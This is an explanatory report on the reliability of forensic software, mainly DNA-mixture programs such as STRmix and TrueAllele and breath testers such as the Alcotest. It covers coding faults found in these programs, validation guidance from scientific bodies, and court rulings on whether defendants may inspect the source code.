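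The developers fixed another fault in the 2.3 series, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient. The program could not store a whole number above 2,147,483,647, and a very long run could exceed that limit. Most such runs stopped with an error message, but a few finished with a wrong ratio, usually too low, which could exclude a true contributor. The list of faults had grown to 15 by May 2024.

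### Public code that nobody checked

Anyone can read the code of Lab Retriever, the free program whose drop-out setting changed the ratio so much in the bloodstain example. Two faults still went unnoticed until Buckleton's team and one of the program's developers tried to reproduce the simplest result, for a sample from one person with no drop-out. Some allele frequencies supplied with the program were wrong, and the program treated any drop-out probability below 5% as 5%.

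The second fault could change the likelihood ratio considerably. Suppose a one-person sample shows only allele 15, which has a frequency of 0.110, and the suspect is 15/15. With no drop-out, the ratio is 1/0.110², or about 83. If the program changes the drop-out probability from zero to 5%, it also has to allow for people who have one 15 and another allele that failed to appear, and the ratio falls to about 47.

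Buckleton and colleagues give a similar example from computer security. Kerberos, a widely used open-source system for checking users' identities, generated its secret keys from numbers that an attacker could guess. Its developers identified the problem in 1988 and added new code the following year, but the program never used it. Everyone assumed that the problem was fixed until someone rediscovered it in 1995. Publishing code lets outsiders check it but gives them no reason to, and few people outside the laboratories know enough about DNA mixtures to do it well. A defence expert preparing for trial has a reason to check the code and is usually paid to do so.

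Volkswagen's diesel cars are a harder case for anyone who relies on tests, because the company programmed them to turn on their full emissions controls only when the software detected an official test. The cars met American limits in the laboratory and emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen dioxide on the road. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cited the scandal in a brief arguing for inspection of DNA software. Buckleton and colleagues reply that testing exposed the deception, when researchers at West Virginia University examined two of the cars. Computer scientists later found the code responsible.

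Repeating the official test would never have revealed the deception, because the cars' software detected the test and made them pass. The researchers discovered it by measuring the cars under conditions the software did not recognise as a test.

### Inspecting the code of breath testers

The most thorough court-supervised code inspections have been of breath testers. In New Jersey, 20 drivers charged with drunk driving challenged Draeger's Alcotest 7110. Draeger at first refused to disclose the code. Michael Patrick King, a retired judge whom the state's Supreme Court had appointed to hear the evidence, found the device reliable without seeing the code. Draeger then joined the case, and the Supreme Court sent it back so that experts could examine the code. Draeger and the drivers each hired a software firm to do so. The Supreme Court then ruled in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008).

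The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, which produces a current when it reacts with alcohol. If the four readings from two breaths disagree too much, the driver gives a third breath. The program then has six readings to store, but the programmer had left room for only four, so it lost the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, found this error, called a buffer overflow, by inspecting the code.

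The device reports the lowest acceptable reading, cut to two decimal places, so the lost reading could decide a case. Suppose that a driver's three breaths give these results:

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.084 |

The second and third breaths agree, and their lowest reading is 0.079, which the device should report as 0.07, below the legal limit of 0.08. If the program loses the 0.079, the next lowest reading is 0.082, and the device reports 0.08.

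Ordinary tests would probably not have caught this fault. The Alcotest had correctly measured solutions with known amounts of alcohol, but the fault affected only the final calculation after a third breath. The court estimated that perhaps 5% of drivers would normally need a third breath.

Both sides' experts also failed to recognise an adjustment when they studied the code. Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer responsible for the code, disclosed near the end of his testimony that the device sometimes raised the fuel-cell reading to compensate for the cell's age, by as much as a quarter of the difference between the two readings. The court accepted the adjustment as scientifically sound, and it relied on the tests with known solutions to reject the drivers' fear that other hidden commands were inflating the results.

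Testimony and the state's own data revealed another problem. New Jersey had long required two breath readings to agree within 0.01 percentage points. After a trial judge misstated the rule in a way that doubled the permitted range, the state had Draeger reprogram the device to match. Thomas Brettell, who had set the original range for the state, conceded that he knew the judge's statement was mathematically wrong. Results from a town using the older software and a county using the newer version showed that third breaths had almost disappeared. The wider range therefore also hid the buffer overflow, which could occur only after a third breath.

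The court did not reject the device, but it ordered the state to recalculate every pending result based on three breaths, using a formula that Shaffer had devised and the court had corrected, and to recheck every result based on two. Any result outside the narrower range could no longer prove that a driver was over the limit. The court could correct old results this way because the Alcotest printed every individual reading, and the overflow had affected only the final figure.

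The court ordered Draeger's software corrected and required future printouts to show the software version that produced them. The state had to recalibrate the devices every six months and give public notice of any change to the software. An expert for the drivers had also alleged thousands of programming errors, but the court regarded most of these as matters of style and imposed no programming standard.

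In Minnesota, inspection of the source code for the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, a breath-test device, mostly supported the device. Dale Underdahl, a driver, asked for the code in 2006, and after he won, judges granted similar requests in more than 4,200 cases. The printed code filled more than 1,113 pages. The drivers hired Computer Forensic Services to analyse it, and the firm concluded that the device gave valid measurements and worked as designed, according to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *In re Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012).

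The drivers then relied on other experts. Timothy Black spent six and a half hours examining the code in Kentucky, identified likely weak points, and designed experiments to test them. He reported that the program did not detect an unplugged heater and could not detect interference from mobile phones. Karl Schubert, who had read the code line by line for Computer Forensic Services, put the margin of error at 10% for a reading of 0.08. The state's experts answered that none of the alleged defects in self-testing or interference detection made the reported numbers inaccurate.

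The one fault they confirmed was that a version of the software sometimes labelled an adequate breath "deficient" if the driver blew very hard. The trial court accepted the device's numerical results but ruled that a "deficient sample" report from that version was unreliable unless other evidence supported it. The court also barred drivers with a numerical result from raising the alleged code defects again at their own trials. The Supreme Court upheld these rulings in 2012, with three justices dissenting. The Associated Press' *High court says Intoxilyzer is reliable* (2012) reported that the decision sent more than 4,000 cases back to the lower courts.

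### When two programs disagree

Running a second program on the same sample can reveal a fault without anyone reading the code. Some developers of STRmix and of EuroForMix, an open-source program, compared the two on DNA mixtures with known contributors. For one contributor to a four-person mixture, STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of about 6 × 10¹⁹, while EuroForMix gave about 0.02, which falsely excluded that person.

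The disagreement alone didn't show which program was wrong, so the researchers compared the ratios for each locus. At one locus, EuroForMix gave a ratio of about 590,000 to 1 against the contributor, while STRmix gave about 155 to 1 in favour. The contributor's two alleles were clearly visible on the chart at that locus, and the researchers could work out that 155 was correct under the programs' assumptions.

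EuroForMix's developer, Øyvind Bleka, then found the mistake. The program groups the alleles that a mixture does not show into one placeholder. It was adding an entry for this placeholder even when the mixture showed every allele on the program's list and there were none left to group. Bleka corrected the mistake and announced it in March 2021.

When the researchers reran 13 four-person mixtures with the mistake corrected, the ratio changed by a factor of more than 1,000 in 9 of 52 comparisons with true contributors and 718 of 3,198 comparisons with non-contributors. Buckleton and colleagues think ordinary validation should have caught the mistake. They also admit that they could not see it in the code even after learning where to look. Bleka had to explain it to them in simplified form, so an outside inspector would probably have struggled too.

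Many disagreements involve no fault. In a Pennsylvania case that the American Civil Liberties Union cited in its brief for Pickett, TrueAllele gave a ratio of 189 billion, while two other methods gave 23 million and 13,000. According to STRmix's reply, the smallest number came from an older method that doesn't need a computer and ignores the heights of the peaks. The results differed because the methods used different amounts of the same data.

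Disagreements between the two leading programs are harder to dismiss. In *People v. Hillary*, a New York murder case, investigators had DNA from under the fingernails of a 12-year-old victim. TrueAllele's result was inconclusive, while STRmix's linked the defendant, Oral Hillary, to the sample. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory that produced the DNA data had not done its own validation of the program. Hillary was acquitted. The ruling did not settle which program had analyzed the sample correctly.

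William Thompson, who studies forensic evidence, examined a similar conflict in a 2023 case report. In a federal case, STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed to the sample. For TrueAllele, it ranged from 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Thompson compared the results locus by locus and traced the gap to differences in the programs' statistical models, the minimum peak height they accepted, and their estimates of each person's share of the DNA. TrueAllele had also used an ad hoc rule to set the ratio at some loci. An inspector could have confirmed that each program correctly carried out its developer's choices without learning which result to believe. To determine which to believe, Thompson called for validation on known samples that closely resemble the evidence in the case.

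## What forensic science bodies ask for

Before Thompson called for tests on samples like the one in the case, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) had asked for much the same in its 2016 report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The report reviewed methods that compare evidence from a crime with samples from a suspect. PCAST advised the White House and could not bind courts or laboratories.

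### PCAST's criteria

PCAST wanted studies to show that a method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate before anyone relies on it in court. A method is repeatable if the same examiner gets the same result from the same samples, and reproducible if different examiners do. It is accurate if it gives the right answer both when two samples share a source and when they don't. The studies must also measure how often each happens. Repeatability is weak evidence on its own, because a faulty program can repeat its mistakes. The STRmix fault that reused one set of random numbers between midnight and 1 a.m. would have made the program look more repeatable than it was.

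PCAST also said that the studies should use samples as poor as those in real cases, and that the examiners should not know the right answers. The researchers should fix the design in advance, have no stake in the outcome, and make their data, software and results available to other scientists. Separate groups should reach similar conclusions. New York's validation of FST failed to meet at least two of these conditions, because the laboratory that developed the program ran the study and never published the data. PCAST did not specify whether "software" meant the source code or only a working copy.

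PCAST thinks juries should hear the upper limit on an error rate as well as the rate itself. For example, an expert whose method made no errors in 100 tests would have to tell the jury that the upper limit is 3%.

A laboratory can also make an error rate look low by including inconclusive results in the total. PCAST gives the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results and 10 false positives in 1,000 tests. Its error rate is 1% across all tests but 100% across the conclusive ones, and prosecutors normally use only conclusive results.

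PCAST did not accept casework experience or accreditation as a substitute for such studies. The former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified that the error rate was about one in 11 million, because the bureau knew of one mistake among 11 million identifications and he assumed that every mistake had been discovered.

### The mixtures PCAST accepted

PCAST favoured DNA software partly because the older method was poor. Analysts had used their own judgment to decide which alleles to count, then calculated the chance that a random person could not be excluded as a contributor. PCAST describes an experiment based on a Georgia rape case in which two analysts had said they could not exclude a man, knowing that another suspect had implicated him. Researchers gave the same DNA evidence to 17 analysts who did not know this. Only one of the 17 agreed with the original analysts, and 12 excluded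 the man. When Texas prosecutors asked for old results to be recalculated in 2015, one figure changed from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36 because laboratories had changed how they did the calculation.

PCAST called the software a major improvement but wanted to know whether each program's method is scientifically valid, and for which samples, and whether the software correctly implements that method. It proposed that groups independent of the developers test the programs on a wide range of mixtures, including some from relatives, and investigate why programs give different results.

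It did not propose a separate procedure for checking the implementation. Tests on known mixtures can expose a coding fault like EuroForMix's, which changed many results, but they are likely to miss one that barely changes the likelihood ratio.

PCAST judged from the published studies that STRmix and TrueAllele appeared reliable for three-person mixtures if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA and the total amount of DNA exceeded the program's minimum. A mixture split 60/30/10 would not qualify. In January 2017, the council issued an addendum that applied the 20% threshold to the person of interest's share instead (Butler, 2024, *History of DNA Mixture Interpretation*). The same mixture would then qualify as evidence about the person who left 30% of the DNA, but not about the one who left 10%.

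PCAST found little published evidence on harder mixtures. Two TrueAllele papers tested 7 and 17 different four-person mixtures, and the STRmix papers tested 2 and 3. Researchers in medical genetics typically use hundreds of samples to validate an important diagnostic method, and a laboratory could prepare that many DNA mixtures within a few weeks. John Buckleton, a co-developer of STRmix, told the council that scientists had analysed many more samples but had not yet collated the data.

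The 2018 STRmix compilation, which included 1,263 four-person mixtures, largely resolved the complaint about numbers. But STRmix's developers compiled it, so it did less to resolve PCAST's complaint that developers had carried out most of the studies themselves. PCAST also knew of no independent group that had compared the different programs.

Butler objects that PCAST never stated the criteria by which it judged the two programs reliable. He also points out that the 20% rule doesn't say how much DNA the minor contributor must have left. A fifth of a 1,000-picogram sample is the DNA from about 30 cells, while a fifth of a 100-picogram sample is the DNA from about three. Both criticisms are fair, although PCAST had consulted Butler in 2016 and reported that he agreed with its finding.

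### NIST and the laboratories' private data

In NIST's 2024 review, Butler and colleagues treat reliability as a matter of degree that depends on the sample's complexity, and they set no similar limit. They consider it wrong to apply a general statement about reliability to a particular case. Anyone assessing a result needs validation data from known samples as complex as the one in the case.

The reviewers originally hoped to assess the reliability of DNA-mixture interpretation from public data. Their 2021 draft received 63 sets of comments, totaling almost 450 pages (NIST, 2024). They then decided that they could not assess the programs' likelihood ratios overall, even with more detailed public data, because a ratio has no true value to compare it with. They still regard probabilistic genotyping as the best available tool for interpreting mixtures, provided that validation on similar samples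 supports each use.

More data would help show how a program performs on a given kind of sample. But Butler and colleagues found that public validation data lacked the necessary detail, such as the laboratory's protocols and the conditions of each test. Journal articles often left out data that an independent reviewer would need. Butler and colleagues urged professional bodies to set minimum requirements and a standard format for validation data, and to recommend that laboratories publish the data.

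In response to the draft, several laboratories said that outsiders had already reviewed their validation studies for accreditation, and they invited the NIST team to examine the studies privately. The team declined. If it had accepted and approved the studies, readers still could not have checked the data themselves and would have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

The NIST team's choice not to examine unpublished studies was reasonable for a review meant to let others judge the evidence. But a favourable report from NIST, which doesn't sell the software or use it in casework, would have been better evidence than a laboratory's own assurance. The team found the public data inadequate and did not determine whether the unpublished studies are any good.

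NIST's argument also applies to code inspection under a protective order. Nobody outside the order could assess what Adams had learned from STRmix's code. However, a defence expert can still explain any faults to the defendant's lawyers and the judge, even if the public never hears about them.

### Guidelines for developers and laboratories

American laboratories get more detailed advice from the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM), a group of scientists mainly from government laboratories in the United States and Canada. SWGDAM still lists its 2015 guidelines for validating DNA-mixture software as current. The guidelines distinguish developmental validation, which establishes what a program can do and where it fails, from internal validation, in which each laboratory tests the program with its own equipment and settings.

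Under the guidelines, developers should publish the program's scientific principles, and laboratories should have documents explaining its methods and formulas. Both kinds of validation should cover true contributors and non-contributors, faint samples, and different numbers of contributors. Laboratories should also test what happens when an analyst enters the wrong number of contributors. Testers should check accuracy by comparing the program's results with hand calculations or another program's results, although the guidelines state that this may not be possible for some complex mixtures.

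SWGDAM's 2015 guidelines require a new validation for any software change that may affect the interpretation or the statistics, and only a performance check for other changes. The performance check that New York's laboratory ran on its revised version of FST would not have satisfied them, but the laboratory made the change four years before the guidelines existed, and SWGDAM did not apply them retroactively.

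The guidelines don't mention source code, so a developer can claim to meet all of them while keeping its code secret. Cybergenetics' *SWGDAM Guidelines for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2023) goes through them paragraph by paragraph and says that TrueAllele complies. It cites more than 40 validation studies, on samples with up to ten unknown contributors, and answers most of the paragraphs on testing by referring to the company's own summary of those studies.

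In its new draft guidance, *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, SWGDAM tells laboratories to test the software on complex mixtures with faint contributors and on samples that may be unsuitable for it, because these reveal its limits. SWGDAM still asks for documentation of the methods and formulas. Perlin (2025) objected in *Comment on Proposed SWGDAM 2025 Guidelines for Internal PGS Validation* that the draft was built around the problems of validating STRmix, his company's main competitor.

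SWGDAM's separate document on casework, *Guidelines for the Use of Probabilistic Genotyping with Autosomal STR Typing Results* (2025), has already taken effect. Analysts must estimate the number of contributors without considering the suspect's profile. Laboratories must also have procedures for data the program can't handle and for comparing its output with what the analyst expected. That comparison can help analysts notice odd results, which is how Queensland's laboratory found the best-known fault in STRmix.

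The American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board published the first formal standard for validating these programs, ANSI/ASB 018, in July 2020. According to Butler, it requires tests on degraded and very faint samples as well as pristine DNA, and a laboratory's internal validation may not go beyond the conditions that the developmental validation covered. For example, if the developer tested mixtures of up to four people, the laboratory could not itself validate the program for five. Laboratories must keep their results so that third parties can examine them. But the standard sets no minimum number of samples, so a laboratory could comply with far fewer than the hundreds PCAST had in mind.

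### Whether to read the code

Coble, Buckleton and colleagues (2016), in *DNA Commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics*, distinguish validation ("is it doing the right thing?") from verification ("is it doing the thing right?"), much as PCAST distinguishes a valid method from a correct implementation. Coble and colleagues want developers to describe their models fully enough for others to reproduce every calculation, and to disclose their test data. Developers should also validate each version of a program separately and tell users about any faults. If a program uses random numbers, users should be able to fix the starting point so that they can repeat a run exactly.

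But the commission did not consider reading source code "a useful fact-finding measure in a legal setting". It argued that rigorous validation by the developer and the laboratory should be enough to reveal coding errors. If a court still wants the code, the commission said, the developer should provide it on terms that protect its commercial interests, which could include supervised reading with no copying. It also recommended keeping the code in a secure repository, mainly so that the software remains available if the supplier closes down.

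STRmix's developers missed 14 faults when they tested it before release, which casts doubt on the commission's confidence in validation. Buckleton was a member of the commission, so the commission was not a disinterested judge of whether outsiders should read developers' code. Its other recommendations are stronger. If New York's laboratory had validated its revised version of FST separately and told users what had changed, defence lawyers would not have needed a court order to learn about the hidden function.

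Some forensic scientists see more value in reading code. In another 2016 paper, which Butler summarises, Haned and colleagues recommended verifying a program by inspecting its code and by independently rewriting it. They thought this would be easiest with open-source software. Peter Gill, a forensic geneticist, co-wrote both this paper and the commission's recommendations. The two are compatible if code review is a routine part of developing a program but a poor way to settle a dispute at trial. The commission accepts code review as a way for developers to verify their work.

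The Forensic Science Regulator, who sets quality standards for forensic work in England and Wales, is more sceptical about relying on tests. *Software validation for DNA mixture interpretation* says that testing finished software is not enough to ensure it is fit for purpose, and that developers need a controlled process in which they repeatedly write, test and correct the program. The guidance dates from 2018, and the current issue leaves its substance unchanged.

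The Regulator suggests checking the calculations by having two programmers independently implement the same statistical model in different languages. If both programs give the same answers to the same inputs, a coding mistake in either is unlikely. This tests the code better than comparing STRmix with TrueAllele, which can disagree because their models differ. The check would not catch a mistake in the model itself, or one that both programmers made by misreading the same formula.

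According to Butler, the Regulator also says that criminal justice has no room for "secret science", but the passage is about the statistical model and the data behind it. Publishing both would let other scientists write their own version of the program without seeing the original code.

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator has a statutory code of practice, whose second version took effect in October 2025. The Regulator tells practitioners how to declare whether they comply with the code, partly to help courts decide whether to admit their evidence.

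The commission accepts supervised reading, which resembles what Cybergenetics first offered Pickett's lawyers. Adams's objection that he could not run the code applies to both. The commission does say that defence scientists should be able to take the developer's training and then buy or otherwise obtain the software. They could then run the finished program on their own samples, but they could not edit its code to see how the result changed.

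## How courts ruled on admission and source-code access

Like the commission, American judges have mostly concluded that a defendant can challenge a DNA program without reading its code. Many relied on earlier rulings about the same program, and the earliest came from Pennsylvania in 2012.

### Rulings that validation is enough

In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), the Pennsylvania Superior Court was the first court to decide whether TrueAllele's results were admissible. It accepted Perlin's view that validation studies are the best test of source code, and reasoned that scientists can validate a program even if the public can't see the code. Journals had published two such studies by then. Perlin was an author of both, which the New Jersey Appellate Division later pointed out but the Pennsylvania judges did not mention. One compared how much information computers and human analysts could get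 from faint samples, which is a different question from whether the code contains mistakes.

The Pennsylvania court also reasoned that TrueAllele was proprietary and that the company could not market it if it were available for free. But disclosing the source code under a protective order does not make the program free.

In *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology*, Siems, Strandburg and Vincent (2022) argue that the usual reasons for protecting trade secrets barely apply to forensic software. One reason is to stop companies from wasting money on industrial espionage and defences against it, but a judge's order to disclose code involves neither. Another is to stop rivals from copying an invention without paying to develop it. But crime laboratories mainly want a program whose results courts will admit, and each favourable ruling makes the next one more likely. A newcomer that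 copied TrueAllele would still lack its record in court. This argument is weaker for STRmix, which already has a long record and could use a competitor's methods immediately. However, both sides' proposed terms in Pickett's case barred competitors from seeing the code.

In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a case about a 1977 murder, California's Court of Appeal ruled much as Pennsylvania's court had. The trial judge had ordered Cybergenetics to give the defence its code under protective conditions. According to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the appeals court overturned the order because Martell Chubbs had not shown specifically why he needed the code. Perlin had disclosed the mathematical model, the validation studies and the operating manuals, and the defence had not explained what the code would add. The court also held that the constitutional right to confront witnesses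 does not entitle a defendant to a trade secret before trial.

That standard is hard to meet because the defendant has to explain what the code would reveal before seeing it. Kevin Johnson's lawyers, for example, learned of FST's hidden function only after a judge ordered the laboratory to give them the code.

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that STRmix was reliable enough under *Daubert*. It disagreed with a trial judge who had cited studies describing review by people independent of the developers as critical. Judge Bove (2026), ruling on TrueAllele in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, summarises the Sixth Circuit's reasoning that scientists can test such a program on mixtures from known people, and that publication in a peer-reviewed journal usually satisfies *Daubert*'s concern with peer review. But such tests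 can't show whether the likelihood ratio that prosecutors quote to juries is the right size.

New York's highest court accepted TrueAllele under the *Frye* test the following year. Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), in *The People v. John Wakefield*, upheld a trial judge's finding that the program's approach was generally accepted. That finding covered its use of peaks below the stochastic threshold, the height below which analysts worry that a person's other allele has dropped out. The court also held that the judge did not err in refusing John Wakefield the source code.

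A lower appeals court had considered Wakefield's right to confront witnesses in 2019. It treated TrueAllele's report as testimony against him, but decided that Perlin was the witness and that Wakefield's lawyers could question him in court. Questioning a developer can reveal a lot, as the Alcotest programmer's testimony did in New Jersey. But developers can't disclose faults they don't know about, and STRmix's developers released software with 14 such faults.

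### Acceptance by scientists with no stake in the tool

New York's highest court had been stricter two years earlier in *People v. Williams* (2020), which concerned FST. The Legal Aid Society, New York City's main public defender, said in a brief for Pickett's case that the court had found it a mistake to treat a string of earlier rulings as proof of reliability. Judges had to make sure FST had support from scientists "with no professional interest in its acceptance".

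This requirement is separate from access to the code. A laboratory could meet it without disclosing code, by having outsiders run a large validation study, and showing the code to defence experts would not be enough to meet it. The requirement also addresses a weakness in *Foley*, where the court counted publication in a journal as outside scrutiny. Journal reviewers don't normally repeat a paper's experiments, and none of TrueAllele's reviewers had its code.

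*Williams* and *Wakefield* are hard to reconcile, because Perlin had written most of the published TrueAllele studies. One difference is that the trial judge in *Wakefield* heard expert witnesses on the program before admitting its results. But a hearing shows only that a judge looked into whether scientists accept the program, and someone still has to check whether those scientists have an interest in its success.

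### The reasoning in *Pickett*

New Jersey's attorney general defended TrueAllele in Pickett's case with Perlin's testimony, the validation studies, and rulings from other states. The Appellate Division found that all three depended on Perlin, because he had written most of the published studies and other courts had relied on those studies and his testimony. Eighteen courts had refused to let outsiders evaluate the code, but the New Jersey judges called this line of authority a "house of cards" because so many of those courts had followed *Foley* without examining it. Although judges normally give weight to a long line of agreeing decisions, the Appellate Division said that repeating a scientific conclusion does not make it reliable.

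The court then asked whose acceptance mattered under *Frye*. It decided that TrueAllele belongs to computer science as well as forensic genetics, so acceptance by geneticists might not be enough. This was important to the decision because the software engineers who testified for Pickett said they could not approve a program without examining its code. The assistant prosecutor eventually conceded that no independent software scientist had ever examined TrueAllele's code.

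The judges also reasoned that, because a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, reviewing the code is the closest substitute. This is only partly right, because reviewing the code can't settle a disagreement between two statistical models, like the one Thompson examined.

Under *Pickett*, a defendant facing evidence from novel DNA software can get the code for a *Frye* hearing by showing a "particularized need" for it. The order can also cover design documents, test records, reports of faults, and logs of changes. The trial judge considers four factors:

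| Factor | What Pickett showed |
|---|---|
| Whether there is a rational basis for the order, including support from expert testimony | A 24-page declaration by Adams, the faults found in other programs, and the lack of any outside check on TrueAllele's code |
| How specific the request is | A list that named the code for the versions used in his case, outside components, development records and validation data |
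| How the court can protect the company's property | Protective orders from other cases, including one that covered STRmix's code in Illinois |
| Anything else particular to the case | A likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against |

The need for expert support limits defendants' access to source code. In *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), the New Jersey court that later decided *Pickett* cancelled an order to produce the algorithms behind BULLETTRAX, a device that makes three-dimensional images of bullets, because the defence had offered nothing concrete to justify it. *Pickett* and *Chubbs* both put the burden on the defendant but differ in what satisfies it. The New Jersey court accepted an expert's account of how software fails, along with examples from similar programs, while the California court required the defendant to show how the specific code would help his case.

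One of those examples, STRmix, was partly wrong. The Appellate Division wrote that analysts had discovered the program's errors after a court forced the company to reveal its code, but later in the same opinion accepted that testing had found them first. The FST example was sounder and would probably have been enough on its own, because the first factor requires only a rational basis.

The court did not find TrueAllele unreliable or decide what Pickett could demand at trial. It also noted that keeping the source code secret could hurt the prosecution. Defendants in other states have used TrueAllele to support claims of innocence, and prosecutors who want to challenge such a result would need the code too. In Pickett's case, the program did not link his co-defendant, Jonathan Ferrara, to any of the samples.

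Access to source code does not guarantee that a court will exclude the software's results either. In March 2025, a trial judge in the New Jersey Superior Court held a hearing on two versions of STRmix and refused to exclude their results (*State v. Paul J Caneiro*, 2025). Tamar Lerer, who had argued Pickett's appeal, was one of the defence lawyers. At the hearing, prosecutors accused Heimdahl of misleading both courts about what code inspection had found in STRmix.

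### The terms of inspection

Perlin estimated that reading TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of code would take eight and a half years. The Appellate Division used this estimate against him, reasoning that a supervised reading session could not be a meaningful review.

Cybergenetics's first offer required supervision and video recording. It also barred the expert from using a storage device or bringing a phone or tablet, and required him to give the company his handwritten notes at the end. Cybergenetics and the prosecutors later dropped some conditions. They let the expert keep his notes and allowed the session to take place at the prosecutor's office, and the company gave up large inspection fees and its lawyers' right to attend.

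They still banned all notes except handwritten ones and kept the automatic $1,000,000 penalty, which applied even to careless mistakes. The state also wanted the defence to buy $3,000,000 of liability insurance and to accept the authority of Pennsylvania's courts over any claim. Adams said he did not believe any expert would take on all liability for a breach.

He also objected that he would not be able to run the code or email biologists and statisticians about parts outside his field. Handwritten notes are also a poor way to record code, because a single misplaced symbol can change its meaning. The judges cited an article pointing out that even the original programmers never wrote modern code by hand.

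The Appellate Division compared these terms with a model order for patent cases from the federal court in northern California, where companies litigate over some of the world's most valuable software. The model order has no financial penalty and lets experts print parts of the code. Cybergenetics therefore offered a man charged with murder stricter terms than companies accept when their opponent is a direct competitor. The Illinois order for STRmix also had no automatic penalty. The court left the details to the trial judge, who could punish a breach as contempt.

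### What the inspections found

The state asked the Appellate Division to reconsider on 16 February 2021. In a notice about the request, Cybergenetics said that courts in seven other cases had rejected similar claims after hearing witnesses, while New Jersey had held no such hearing about the code. The complaint about the evidence was fair, but the Appellate Division had already noted that the state never asked to call Adams as a witness.

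The trial judge issued a protective order on 1 March, and the state asked for permission to appeal three weeks later. *TrueAllele Source Code*, Cybergenetics' list of rulings on the subject, includes no later step in the case and records neither an inspection nor a decision on whether TrueAllele is reliable. *Pickett* is therefore important for its legal reasoning but provides no evidence about the quality of the code.

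A federal judge in Pittsburgh ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code a few weeks after *Pickett*. Police had found a handgun in a car, and TrueAllele gave a ratio of 21.4 trillion for Lafon Ellis's DNA in a mixture that probably came from four people. Before issuing the order, the court asked prosecutors whether Cybergenetics would disclose the code under conditions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), prosecutors answered that the company was unwilling but attached its proposed terms.

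According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny*, the company at first planned to let the experts in both cases read the code on an iPad and take notes with pen and paper, but not run the code. The defence teams objected and won the right to an electronic copy they could run and test.

Ellis's experts reviewed the code under a protective order. Ellis then pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on their findings. One of the experts later testified for Hunter Anderson, the defendant in the case that reached Bove. The expert said he would have liked more access than he had received in *Ellis*, but he did not identify a specific fault in TrueAllele.

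Bove took this as a sign that Anderson's demand for the code had little merit. It is some evidence in TrueAllele's favour, since a defence expert had good reason to mention a serious fault. But the protective order in *Ellis* limited what the expert could say, just as a similar order had limited Adams after he inspected STRmix. Bove answered that Anderson's lawyers could have asked the Pittsburgh court to relax the order and never did. The public still doesn't know whether the experts found nothing important or found something they could not discuss.

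### How often courts refused

Cybergenetics' list covers 24 state prosecutions. Courts refused access to the code in 14 and ordered it in two. In the other eight, the list records only an admissibility ruling that discussed the code. The two orders came in *Pickett* and in *Commonwealth v. Watson*, a case in Fairfax County, Virginia. When the judge in *Watson* granted the request in 2019, nobody had filed a motion to block it.

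The two decisions on the list that came after *Pickett* both went against the defendant. In the more recent one, *State v. Deeds*, a judge in Dodge County, Georgia, refused access on 12 February 2026 after hearing expert witnesses.

The totals overstate how many judges studied the question independently. In seven of the 14 refusals, the court held no hearing with witnesses about the code. Pennsylvania and Georgia account for 11 of the 24 cases, and judges in the same state tend to follow each other. The list contains no federal cases, so it leaves out both the *Ellis* order, which would have raised the number of orders for access from two to three, and *Anderson*, the company's biggest victory.

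Representative Mark Takano of California introduced a bill in 2019 that would have stopped companies from using trade secrets to keep evidence from criminal defendants. According to Siems and colleagues, his 2021 version would also have given defendants an explicit right to the source code of forensic software.

### Testability without the code

In *Anderson*, Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's identification. The state laboratory could not determine whether his DNA was on the gun, but TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. He pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal over the DNA evidence. In March 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose area includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, ruled against him.

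Bove wrote that the question under *Daubert* is whether a method can be tested, and that Anderson's lawyers had the means to test this one. They could use a computer running TrueAllele, the DNA profiles from the case, and about 27,000 other profiles from a university laboratory. They also had the algorithm, records of the company's own tests, and a log of changes to the code. Bove thought they could also have compared these materials with the public code of other DNA programs. That suggestion is weak because another program's code cannot show whether TrueAllele's code follows its own formulas. The log was more useful because a complete one would reveal changes like the one New York's laboratory made to FST.

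The prosecution's best evidence was that Cybergenetics had run the same data through five DNA programs from other developers, and all five gave ratios similar to TrueAllele's. A coding fault that badly distorted this result would have to appear in all six programs, which is unlikely. The company ran the comparison itself, but it gave the results to the defence, whose experts could have repeated the runs. For this sample, the comparison is probably better evidence about possible coding faults than the 42 validation studies the prosecution also cited.

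The error rates deserve less confidence. Perlin's study of Virginia casework found a false-inclusion rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, the prosecution's expert estimated a rate of about one in 146 trillion. Nobody has made 146 trillion comparisons, so that estimate is only as reliable as the statistical model and code used to calculate it.

Anderson's expert also relied on an average, saying that software typically has six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about 1,000 in TrueAllele. Bove called this speculation. An average for all software can't show that any error affected Anderson's result, and most errors in a program that size probably don't affect the likelihood ratio. But the defence was not allowed to read the code, so it could hardly be more specific.

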